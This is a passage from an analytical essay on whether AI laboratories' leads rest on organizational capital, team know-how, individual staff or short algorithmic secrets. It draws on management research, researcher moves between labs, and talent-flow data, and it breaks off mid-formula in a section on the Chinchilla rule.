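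The closest parallel to an AI laboratory in Gibbons and Henderson's account is drug research. From the 1980s, firms such as Merck needed scientists who would help colleagues find drugs and also keep up with university biology, which meant doing publishable research. Nobody could specify how many papers the scientists should publish or how much help they should give. The scientists had to trust that good science would earn rewards even in years without a drug, and the managers had to trust that the scientists weren't just building reputations. Henderson and Cockburn measured how much firms rewarded publication and how much one person controlled the research budget. Adding these two measures to a statistical model raised the share of variation in research productivity that the model explained from 49 to 66 per cent. Most of the industry agreed that the practice worked, but it still spread slowly.

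### General Motors and Toyota

General Motors (GM) had far more opportunity than most companies to copy a rival, Toyota, and Helper and Henderson (2014) trace its failure to do so. In 1986, GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, took 31 hours to assemble a car and Toyota's Takaoka plant took 16, after adjustments to make the figures comparable. Framingham had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars and Takaoka had 45. GM's share of the American market fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2009, when the company went bankrupt.

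The pensions and health care GM owed to retired workers, which many people blame for GM's problems, cost about $1,600 per car in 2005, but its cars were already selling for $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas in 2000. GM also had money to invest, and between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda at the time. Toyota's methods weren't secret either. Gibbons and Henderson count more than 300 books and 3,000 articles about the company and its management.

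GM even had a working example of Toyota's practices at NUMMI, a joint venture that the two companies opened in 1984 in a Californian plant GM had closed two years earlier. The old plant had been one of GM's least productive. Unexcused absence often exceeded 20 per cent, and the workers had over 1,000 unresolved grievances. Toyota agreed to rehire the whole union leadership, and 99 per cent of the new plant's assembly workers had worked there for GM. NUMMI's productivity and quality became comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan.

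Nearly the same workers, in the same place, therefore produced very different results under different management. That rules out the workforce and Japanese culture as explanations of the gap. It also fits the Indian experiment's finding that people who know the methods can install them quickly. But GM failed to spread what it had learned. Chevrolet, one of its main brands, did not come close to Toyota and Honda in quality rankings until 2012.

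Helper and Henderson describe most of the obstacles at GM. During the 1970s and 1980s, GM's past success led senior managers to deny or misread the threat. After they decided to adopt Toyota's methods, they needed time to understand them, and then had trouble building the relational contracts that the methods required. GM had long treated its workers and suppliers as interchangeable, divided expertise between departments with little overlap, and made decisions by financial criteria. Employees with that experience had little reason to believe that they could stop the line without being punished, or suggest an improvement without a colleague losing his job.

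Dyer and Hatch studied American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and an American carmaker. From 1990 to 1996, the average supplier halved its defects on parts for Toyota but cut them by only 26 per cent for its largest American customer. The same suppliers made both sets of parts, so at least some of the know-how must have been in their relationships with Toyota.

The contrast with the Indian mills probably comes from differences in scale and in the type of practice. An owner with two or three plants can order his managers to count the yarn every day and check that they do. The head of GM could have a cord installed in every plant, but he couldn't make hundreds of thousands of people believe in it. Helper and Henderson also point out that GM might have caught up by developing methods of its own. Its long decline is stronger evidence that copying Toyota was hard than that Toyota's lead was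 secure.

### How AI laboratories manage their training teams

No survey seems to have scored AI laboratories' management practices, and nobody has assigned such practices to them at random, so the evidence is testimony from people in the industry. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, which outsiders can't check.

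Lambert distinguishes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from post-training, which shapes its behaviour afterwards. A laboratory does only a few big pretraining runs a year, so everyone's improvements have to fit into those. Lambert thinks a laboratory cannot enlarge the group that makes the final decisions about architecture and data, but can easily add people to collect data or write tests. He therefore advises companies to keep the core team small as they grow, and to separate teams only where their work doesn't have to be designed together. The NK model implies the same advice, since this arrangement leaves interdependent choices to people who talk to one another every day.

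Most of the failures Lambert lists are failures of agreement between people. Leaders impose a technical decision that the experiments don't support. Senior directors hold up a release until it includes results from their own groups. Teams force their way into the project, or the company includes everyone's contributions in the final model even if that makes the model worse. Lambert says that such an organization can do plenty of good small-scale research and still fail to "put it together". A researcher needs the same trust in her managers to accept that her idea is left out of the model as she needs to report that it failed, so these are partly failures of relational contracts, although Lambert doesn't use the term.

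He also thinks, based on the pace of releases, that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team had a good culture when he wrote, that Google took the longest to develop one, and that Meta was still looking for one. Because he infers the quality of the organization from its results, his judgments can't serve as evidence that organization produced those results. A company with more computing power or better data would also release good models quickly.

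Lambert gives figures for his own project, Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2 with more than 20 authors that ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model and used between 100 and 600 AI chips at a time. He estimates that a team doing this work all year round would have finished about a month sooner. That month, out of a little over four, is a rough measure of a standing team's advantage over one that has to start up again. He also says that two to four focused engineers could now apply the published approach, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. On this evidence, followers need far fewer resources than leaders and an unbroken routine helps modestly, but Tülu 3 was a medium-sized project that adjusted existing models. Lambert calls compute the largest determinant of success.

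Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on making sure the company's culture is good. Anthropic then had 2,500 people, too many for him to be involved in every detail of training. Every two weeks he talks to the whole company for an hour from a document of three or four pages, and then takes questions. He tries to be frank about problems to build a reputation for telling staff the truth.

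In Gibbons and Henderson's terms, the talks deal with clarity and the reputation with credibility. A third of a chief executive's time is a large commitment, which suggests that Amodei means what he says, but it doesn't show that the effort works. Amodei added that other AI companies, which he didn't name, were suffering from "decoherence" and infighting, but he competes with them for staff and investors, and he gave no example that anyone could check.

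In the same interview, Amodei repeated a hypothesis he has held since 2017, that clever techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do. He lists computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, a suitable objective for the model, and methods that keep the calculation numerically stable, but not organization. Both views could be right if these ingredients determine how good a model is and culture determines whether 2,500 people can deliver them together and on time. If so, a rival with the same list and enough money would still need people who can work together, though the experience of the weaving mills suggests that it could acquire some of that ability within months.

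## What leaves with staff and what stays behind

When a researcher leaves a laboratory, she takes her skills with her, her colleagues lose someone they knew how to work with, and the code and records she wrote stay behind. How much the laboratory loses depends on whether its know-how is mainly in individuals, in teams, or in the firm's tools and procedures. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, leans towards individuals. It repeats an unnamed AI technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. If the know-how were entirely in individuals, a rich company could reach the frontier by hiring a few dozen of these people.

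Economists have studied the same question in other kinds of work by looking at what happens to performance when workers change, move to competitors or die.

### A car plant and an aircraft factory

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed one assembly plant of a large car maker through a production year, using records of defects at hundreds of points along the line. Defects per car fell by about 70 per cent in the first eight weeks. The plant started the year with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift's defect rate was about as low as the first's from the beginning. If only the first shift's workers had known what the plant had learned, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate and gone through the same improvement.

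Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge, although the plant acquired it through them. For example, a worker might notice that a bolt is hard to reach. Once an engineer moves the bolt or changes the instructions, the next worker doesn't have that problem. Levitt and colleagues consider their result consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work. This is good evidence that a firm can hold know-how separately from its people, at least where the work repeats the same steps thousands of times.

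Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner between 1970 and 1984 shows how a firm can lose what it has learned. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) analysed the hours of labour that went into each plane. Hours per plane fell as output accumulated, as is normal, but rose again when demand dropped in the 1970s and Lockheed slowed production. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it relates hours to the total number of planes built, which never goes down.

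Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 61 per cent of its experience from one year to the next. At that rate, 37 per cent would be left after two years without production, and 23 per cent after three. The yearly loss of 39 per cent is almost the same as the 40 per cent that Corrado and colleagues assumed for firm-specific resources. Only part of the experience carried over when Lockheed introduced a new version of the plane.

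Benkard connected the forgetting with layoffs and with union rules that moved the remaining workers to unfamiliar jobs, but turnover may not be the usual cause. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. It also found rapid forgetting, but hiring and departures did not significantly affect productivity. Shipyards that started late were more productive at first than the early ones had been at the same stage, but once they were building ships, they seemed to gain nothing further from what other yards were learning.

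A frontier laboratory's small experiments are probably like the car plant's work, because the laboratory runs them every day with the same software. Its largest training runs are more like Lockheed's planes, because they are few and the design changes each time. A laboratory that stopped doing large runs for a year might lose much of its skill at them even if nobody resigned.

### Analysts, surgeons and inventors

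Factory workers follow a process that someone else designed, so they may be a poor guide to researchers. Stock analysts at investment banks are more like researchers, since they work with their own ideas and build personal reputations. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) follows analysts whom clients had ranked among the best in a yearly magazine poll. Those who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. A magazine article on the same research, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks between 1988 and 1996 and reports an average drop of about 20 per cent.

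The drop was largest for analysts who moved to a bank with weaker capabilities and for those who moved alone. It lasted two years for analysts who moved between banks of similar capability. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank showed no significant decline.

An analyst probably gets good offers just after an unusually good year, so her performance would fall back even if she stayed. But this would apply equally to analysts who moved to stronger banks, and they kept their performance. The strongest banks might also judge recruits' prospects well and simply hire the people whose success was going to last.

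*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) avoided some of these problems by comparing the same people's results at different workplaces. Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operated at more than one hospital. The study covered over 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995, and adjusted death rates for how ill the patients were. Surgeons who had recently done more operations at a hospital had lower adjusted death rates there, but more operations elsewhere made no significant difference.

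A surgeon's general skill would have improved with practice at any hospital, so part of what the surgeon learned must have been specific to one hospital, such as how to work with its nurses, anaesthetists and equipment. The causation could also run the other way if hospitals send more patients to surgeons who are doing well there. An AI researcher who learns which colleague to ask about a strange result also gains knowledge specific to her workplace, although her software is easier to move than an operating theatre.

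Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, have the cleanest evidence on teams because they studied deaths, which are not career decisions. Using American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012, they compared the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died early with similar inventors who had not lost a collaborator. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15 per cent lower. The loss was concentrated in close-knit teams and was larger when people had worked together for longer. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out general disruption of the firm as the main cause.

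Two people who work together well therefore have something that neither can take to a new partner. A 15 per cent fall is serious for the survivors, but it would not bring down a company with hundreds of other inventors. Unlike an inventor who dies, one who resigns may go to work for a competitor.

### What a new employer learns

Research on learning by hiring tracks knowledge to the firm that receives it. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) did this with patent citations. After a firm hired an inventor, its citations to her earlier patents rose by about 219 per cent, relative to similar patents by people who had not moved. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work. Her share stayed high for years, although one would expect it to shrink as colleagues picked up her ideas. Much of the "learning" was therefore the recruit continuing her own work,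 which the firm would lose if she left.

How much a firm learns from a recruit also depends on the firm's own habits. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the new employer was less tied to its existing technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. By this evidence, a young company would learn more from a recruit than an established laboratory with its own way of doing the same work.

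Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the idea to AI workers, using over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and a network of about 16,000 American companies. They estimated a production function like Syverson's, with an extra term for the AI investments of the firms that each company had hired its AI staff from. Companies gained two to three times as much from these investments as from the equivalent investments in ordinary information technology.

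Hiring AI workers raised productivity significantly when they came from firms with few layers of management that relied heavily on quick trials of new products, but hiring from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the broad experience that AI workers get in flat, experimental firms. If the same is true of frontier laboratories, the small core teams that Lambert recommends have a drawback, because each member sees more of the whole system and can take more knowledge of it to another employer.

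Most of the companies in this study use AI but don't train frontier models. A company may also hire more AI staff because it is already doing well. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using outside influences on hiring, such as differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements.

### What each answer predicts for a laboratory

The studies suggest that know-how is partly in all three places, in proportions that depend on the work. Taken to the extreme, each possibility predicts something different when staff move, and so does the possibility that a lead rests on secrets:

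| Know-how mainly in | One researcher leaves | A whole team leaves | A company hires one researcher | A company starts with a whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Loss in proportion to her talent | Sum of the individual losses | Quick gain | Quick start |
| Teams | Lasting loss for close colleagues | Severe loss until a new team forms | Small gain at first | Quick start |
| The firm's tools, records and procedures | Little change | Delay, then recovery | Small gain | Slow start, because the tools stay behind |
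| Secrets | No loss of capability, but a rival catches up | No loss of capability, but a rival catches up | Quick gain, once | Quick start, but no lasting advantage |

The former employer still has a secret after it leaks, so its own models don't get worse. It loses only its lead over its rivals.

A new company's quick start is weak evidence, because only the view that know-how is in a firm's tools and procedures predicts a slow start. Better evidence is what happens to the company the founders left, and to the new company if its founders later leave.

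### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, which described OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Fletcher and Khan (2026) report in *Pathways to AGI*, a critical history of the industry, that the founding group had spent two to four years at OpenAI.

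By December 2021, Anthropic had published research on its own models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The group had thus rebuilt a training system in less than a year, though at a smaller scale. It took longer to match OpenAI's models. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, on the same day as OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which scored about as well as GPT-4 on public tests, followed a year later.

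OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much when Anthropic's founders left. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about twenty months later, and led the field for about a year after releasing it. Enough know-how had evidently stayed behind, either with the remaining staff or, as in the car plant, in the code and records. Nobody can tell how much sooner OpenAI would have had GPT-4 if the founders had stayed.

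Other things also helped Anthropic. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. OpenAI had already published the main facts about GPT-3 and about how performance improves with scale, partly in papers that Anthropic's founders had written. Training a model of that size then cost millions of dollars, and a newcomer could rent the chips. A group leaving today with the same skills would need far more computing power to get as close to the frontier.

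### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with people from several companies. Fletcher and Khan name Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Kyle Kosic, an OpenAI engineer. They argue that xAI's founders did not form a coherent intellectual programme, unlike the groups that started Anthropic and Thinking Machines. They base this judgment on career histories and published work, and did not measure coherence.

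xAI announced its first model, Grok, in November 2023, eight months after it began. By its own figures, the model beat GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and lost to GPT-4. Grok 3, released in February 2025, scored close to the best models of the day. xAI therefore needed about two years to get near the frontier without an intact team, so a team with a shared history can't be a necessary condition.

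xAI did have unusually large amounts of other resources. Musk raised billions of dollars, and in 2024 the company built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips in about four months. By 2023, Meta and others had also published detailed accounts of how to train large models and released free software for doing it. xAI may have used computing power to make up for a lack of know-how, or its founders may have brought plenty of know-how from their previous employers.

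The founders' later departures are more revealing. Kosic went back to OpenAI in May 2024 and Babuschkin left in July 2025. If TensorFeed, a little-known website, has counted correctly, none of the 11 co-founders was still at xAI in April 2026. xAI kept releasing new models after Kosic and Babuschkin had gone, which fits the view that a company can absorb what its founders know within a couple of years. It is unknown whether those models would have been better if the founders had stayed.

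### Meta after Llama 4

Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral AI, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, where they helped write the 2023 paper on its first Llama model. Mistral began in spring 2023, and by September it had released a small model that beat a larger Meta model on Mistral's own tests. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the Llama paper's 14 authors were still at Meta.

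Meta released two further generations of Llama while that team was breaking up, so the departures didn't stop it from training models. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users. This could be a delayed effect of losing the team, but it could equally be the result of a failed technical bet or tougher competition.

Mark Zuckerberg responded by buying talent. In June 2025 Meta took a large stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, came to lead Meta's AI work. In July Meta offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new Superintelligence Labs, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In October Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Wang et al. cite the cuts as a sign that having top researchers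 doesn't by itself turn their knowledge into an organizational capability.

Such pay doesn't show that any one person knows enough to build a frontier model. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports that Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States in three years. If a researcher made that spending 0.1 per cent more productive, she would be worth $600 million to Meta, even if she knew only a small part of what it takes to train a model.

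Meta released Muse Spark, the rebuilt organization's first model, in April 2026, nine months after the hiring drive began. By most accounts the model was far better than Llama 4 and brought Meta back among the leading companies, but did not put Meta ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The recovery fits nearly every row of the table, since the recruits may have brought talent, working relationships or their former employers' secrets.

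Meta had also gained new managers, a new structure, more chips, closer access to Scale AI's data, and a year of other companies' published research to use. It already had thousands of engineers and some of the largest data centres in the world, so the case provides little evidence of what a similar group of recruits could do at a smaller company.

Some of the recruits are already leaving. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported on 9 September that Tulloch, known as one of the best-paid employees in the industry, had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse family of models and its assistant, which it had announced the day before. The timing suggests that he or Meta thought his presence mattered until the launch. Singh and Agrawal found that a recruit remains important for years, so his presence might matter afterwards too.

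### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab has a more close-knit team than xAI but less computing power. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it with colleagues who had worked on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Fletcher and Khan, who date its founding to October 2024, expected the company to progress faster because it brought together people with hands-on knowledge of GPT-4o's post-training.

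The company raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that by January 2026 the company had released a few research papers and one product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt open models to their own tasks. It had not released a widely available model of its own. In its own first fifteen months, xAI had released Grok and an improved version of it.

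This comparison seems to favour computing power over teams, but it is unfair. Thinking Machines may not have been trying to produce a general model quickly, and Tinker is a sensible first product for people who specialise in post-training. The company also lost some of its team early on.

The departures came in waves:

- Late 2025: Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta.
- January 2026: Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders, and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, returned to OpenAI. Reports followed that at least two more researchers were leaving.
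- April 2026: Meta had reportedly hired at least seven members of the founding team, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). They included Joshua Gross, who NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* describes as having helped build Tinker.
- August 2026: Metz moved again, from OpenAI to Meta, as Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, confirmed with a source.

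Kahn and Goldman offer several reasons why people left Thinking Machines in January. Established companies could pay far more in cash, and their shares were less risky. These companies also had more chips, and Thinking Machines may not have been able to get enough for the research its staff wanted to do. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with employees described frustration with the product's direction, but thought that it had been resolved and that money mattered most. None of these reasons implies that the team worked badly together.

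Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz worked together at OpenAI, left for the same start-up and went back together. The research on analysts suggests that people who are more productive with familiar colleagues have a reason to move in groups, and that employers have a reason to hire them that way. But friends with similar job offers might move together even if it didn't make them more productive.

By April 2026 Thinking Machines had about 130 employees, more than four times as many as at its launch, and had recruited Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, as chief technology officer. Nvidia announced an investment in March and agreed to provide computing infrastructure. If the company produces strong models without most of its founders, that will be better evidence that the firm itself holds know-how than a fast start would have been. But since it also has a new chief technology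 officer and more chips, it will again be unclear which change made the difference.

Metz worked for three companies in about two years, one of them twice. When staff change jobs this often, a secret simple enough to remember is unlikely to stay in one laboratory for long. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take such information with them but can't make them forget it, and California courts won't enforce most clauses that bar people from working for a competitor.

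### Counting moves between laboratories

Individual cases attract attention because the people are famous. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

| Company | Average growth in these staff per year since 2022 | People hired for each one who left | Minimum share of staff with under a year's service |
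|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 60% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 21% |

The last column is my calculation from the growth rates, not Zeki's. A staff that grows by 152 per cent in a year is 2.52 times as large at the end, so at most 40 per cent of the staff at the end of the year were there at the start. The actual growth rate in any one year will differ from the average.

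The table fits poorly with the theory that know-how builds up slowly in teams. Prescott and Visscher's model implies that a firm growing this fast should know little about its recruits and put many of them in the wrong jobs, yet Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders. They may get newcomers up to speed quickly, as the car plant did with its second shift. Another possibility is that a small group of long-serving people makes the important decisions while everyone else works on parts that are easier to separate. Headcounts can't distinguish between these explanations.

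The ratio of hires to leavers is easy to misread as a measure of loyalty. A fast-growing company has a high ratio even if many people leave. One can estimate the share who leave from

share leaving = growth rate / (ratio − 1)

This gives annual departure rates of about 7 per cent for Anthropic and 21 per cent for OpenAI, a threefold difference, although OpenAI's ratio was nearly four times lower. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025.

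DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of those who left in the past 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners. These shares alone don't show the net loss of such specialists that Zeki reports. Their number would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than about 1.2 people per leaver. If it hired two, then for every 100 leavers it lost 19 such specialists and gained 31. If Zeki's figures are right, DeepMind did lose experience, since a recruit doesn't replace the working relationships of the person who left.

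The venture capital firm SignalFire found a similar pattern in an earlier count reported by Fortune (2025). Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

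Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Hiring became more concentrated, with the tenth of firms that received the most AI workers taking 73.0 per cent of them in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010.

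The leading firms changed often, however. Li and colleagues scored each firm with a version of PageRank, which gives a firm a high score if it hires from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the core firms for AI workers were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5 per cent for other workers. If every core firm were equally likely to drop out each year and none came back, only 20 per cent of the AI core would be left after five years, compared with 61 per cent of the core for other workers. The true figures are probably higher because the largest technology companies are unlikely to drop out. Even so, firms seem to remain the most attractive employers for AI workers for less time than factories remain the most productive.

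Firms that rose in the AI network had higher market values afterwards, even with workforce size and assets held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's score was associated with about 2.3 per cent higher market value a year later. The link with earnings was weaker, and costs relative to revenue did not fall noticeably. Recruits may bring useful knowledge, as the idea of learning by hiring suggests, but Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm with good prospects may attract both workers and investors.

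These data don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not listed companies, and they stop before most of the growth in generative AI. They also count each move once, whether the person founded a field or recently graduated. Zeki's data cover the frontier laboratories but leave out managers and executives, who may know the most about how the parts fit together. Neither dataset records what the movers knew or how well the models performed afterwards.

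Attempts to protect secrets may drive staff away. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and begun holding back some strategically important ones for six months to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline in DeepMind's figures coincided with these changes. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly asked to build products. The drug firms that Henderson and Cockburn studied had let their scientists publish in return for their work on drugs, and DeepMind may have broken a similar unwritten agreement. But rivals also offered cash and shares that might soon be worth a great deal, which alone could have caused the departures.

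DeepMind's losses in 2026 are the largest test so far of whether a lab keeps its know-how when people leave. In June, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start a company called Discovery Loop. The models Google releases in the months after such departures are mostly the work of the staff it had beforehand, so any effect would show later, mixed with the effects of everyone Google has hired since.

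## Leads that rested on a single idea

Staff who change employers take ideas with them as well as skills, and some ideas in AI take only a few minutes to explain. The argument that such ideas, and not organizational capital, explain laboratories' leads has four premises:

1. Some of the findings that improve AI models most are short enough to pass on in a conversation.
2. Such a finding multiplies the value of all the computing power that a laboratory applies it to.
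3. A competent rival can use the finding as soon as someone explains it.
4. Findings of this kind account for most of the distance between laboratories.

Some of the field's most important findings can be stated briefly. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of attention, which lets a model relate each word of a text to the other words and is the central mechanism of the transformer architecture that most current language models use. They think an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call.

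The multiplying effect is real too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so that better algorithms nearly tripled the value of a chip each year. Laboratories also increased the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year. Together, these trends raised effective compute about fifteenfold a year. If that continues, a laboratory whose private finding makes training g times as efficient is ahead of an otherwise equal rival by

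lead in years = ln g / ln 15

Doubling efficiency is worth about three months, half as much as in the earlier illustration with fourfold growth. A tenfold gain is worth about ten months.

It is less clear that rivals can use such findings at once. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it, a year later. Also in June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have gained an advantage in every later model. But the method was public from June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made it famous, more than five years later.

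### A forecast from 2024

The best-known statement of the view comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024, he estimated that stealing American laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times as large. He also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year, or 100 over four years. If a few laboratories made all these gains and kept them private, everyone else would then need 100 times as many chips to keep up.

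At fifteenfold growth a year, an advantage of 10 to 100 times is a lead of 10 to 20 months. A rival that couldn't get more chips, and relied only on algorithms that improved threefold a year, would take about two years to close a tenfold gap.

Aschenbrenner thought that people underrated secrets because laboratories had until recently published almost everything. He expected the gaps between laboratories to become much wider unless the secrets leaked, and he forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that a spy could learn them at a San Francisco party. But he thought that laboratories could protect their secrets, because probably only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Several people in quantitative trading had told him that they could destroy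 their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet such firms keep their advantage.

He also gives a historical example. In autumn 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish them. Early the next year Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite wrongly. With no published result from Fermi to correct the error, the German project chose heavy water. Keeping that one number private may have delayed the German project by years, though historians disagree about how much the error mattered to a project that had far less money than the American one.

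Later events in the same field fit his view less well. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. It needed the intervening years mainly to build the reactors and plants that made the plutonium.

Aschenbrenner's forecast period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a government that had stolen the secrets would not announce it. The theft he describes in most detail was by a Google engineer, whom American prosecutors charged in 2024. The engineer pasted confidential text into a note-taking program and exported it as PDF files. According to the indictment, he took more than 500 files, mainly about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. These files were more like a training codebase than a trick that can be described in one line.

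### Two remarks by Dario Amodei

People on both sides of the question can quote Amodei. In March 2025 he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, and said he wanted the United States government to help against Chinese industrial espionage, among other things. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he describes many algorithmic secrets as "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

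In August 2025 John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, raised this remark on his interview podcast, Cheeky Pint. He asked how a laboratory could keep a commercial lead if its intellectual property left with its employees every evening. Amodei replied that some things were like that, but that as the field matured, leads depended more on "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He said that other people soon discovered simple changes to the transformer independently. Things that were hard to engineer tended to be collective, and he thought them harder to leak and much easier to defend.

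The remarks are compatible, because the first is about how much a secret is worth and the second is about how long it lasts. For example, a finding that cuts the cost of training by 10 per cent saves a company $100 million on a billion-dollar training run. It also makes training 1.11 times as efficient, which is a two-week lead by the formula above. A secret can therefore be worth stealing even if it explains almost none of a nine-month lead.

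Many secrets together could give a longer lead than one. If a laboratory makes one such finding a month and each stays private for ten months, it has ten at any time. If their effects multiply, it is 2.9 times as efficient as a rival with no secrets of its own, and its lead is just under five months. The reason one laboratory kept finding more secrets than its rivals might still be organizational.

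The remarks are still in some tension. If rivals soon discover simple ideas anyway, stealing one saves only the time needed to discover it, and the case for government protection is weaker than the $100 million figure suggests. Each remark also suited its setting. Amodei was asking for help when he made the first. He made the second in answer to a businessman's question about commercial leads, and he benefits if investors believe that Anthropic can defend its position.

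He told Collison that building models was a little like baking a cake, because one chef can't make it exactly as another does, even on request. He was explaining why customers don't find models interchangeable, but if the same is true of training, it is a case of causal ambiguity.

### The Chinchilla rule

The Chinchilla rule is a good test of how long a short secret lasts, because part of its history is public. A laboratory planning a training run has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The compute it needs is roughly

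compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

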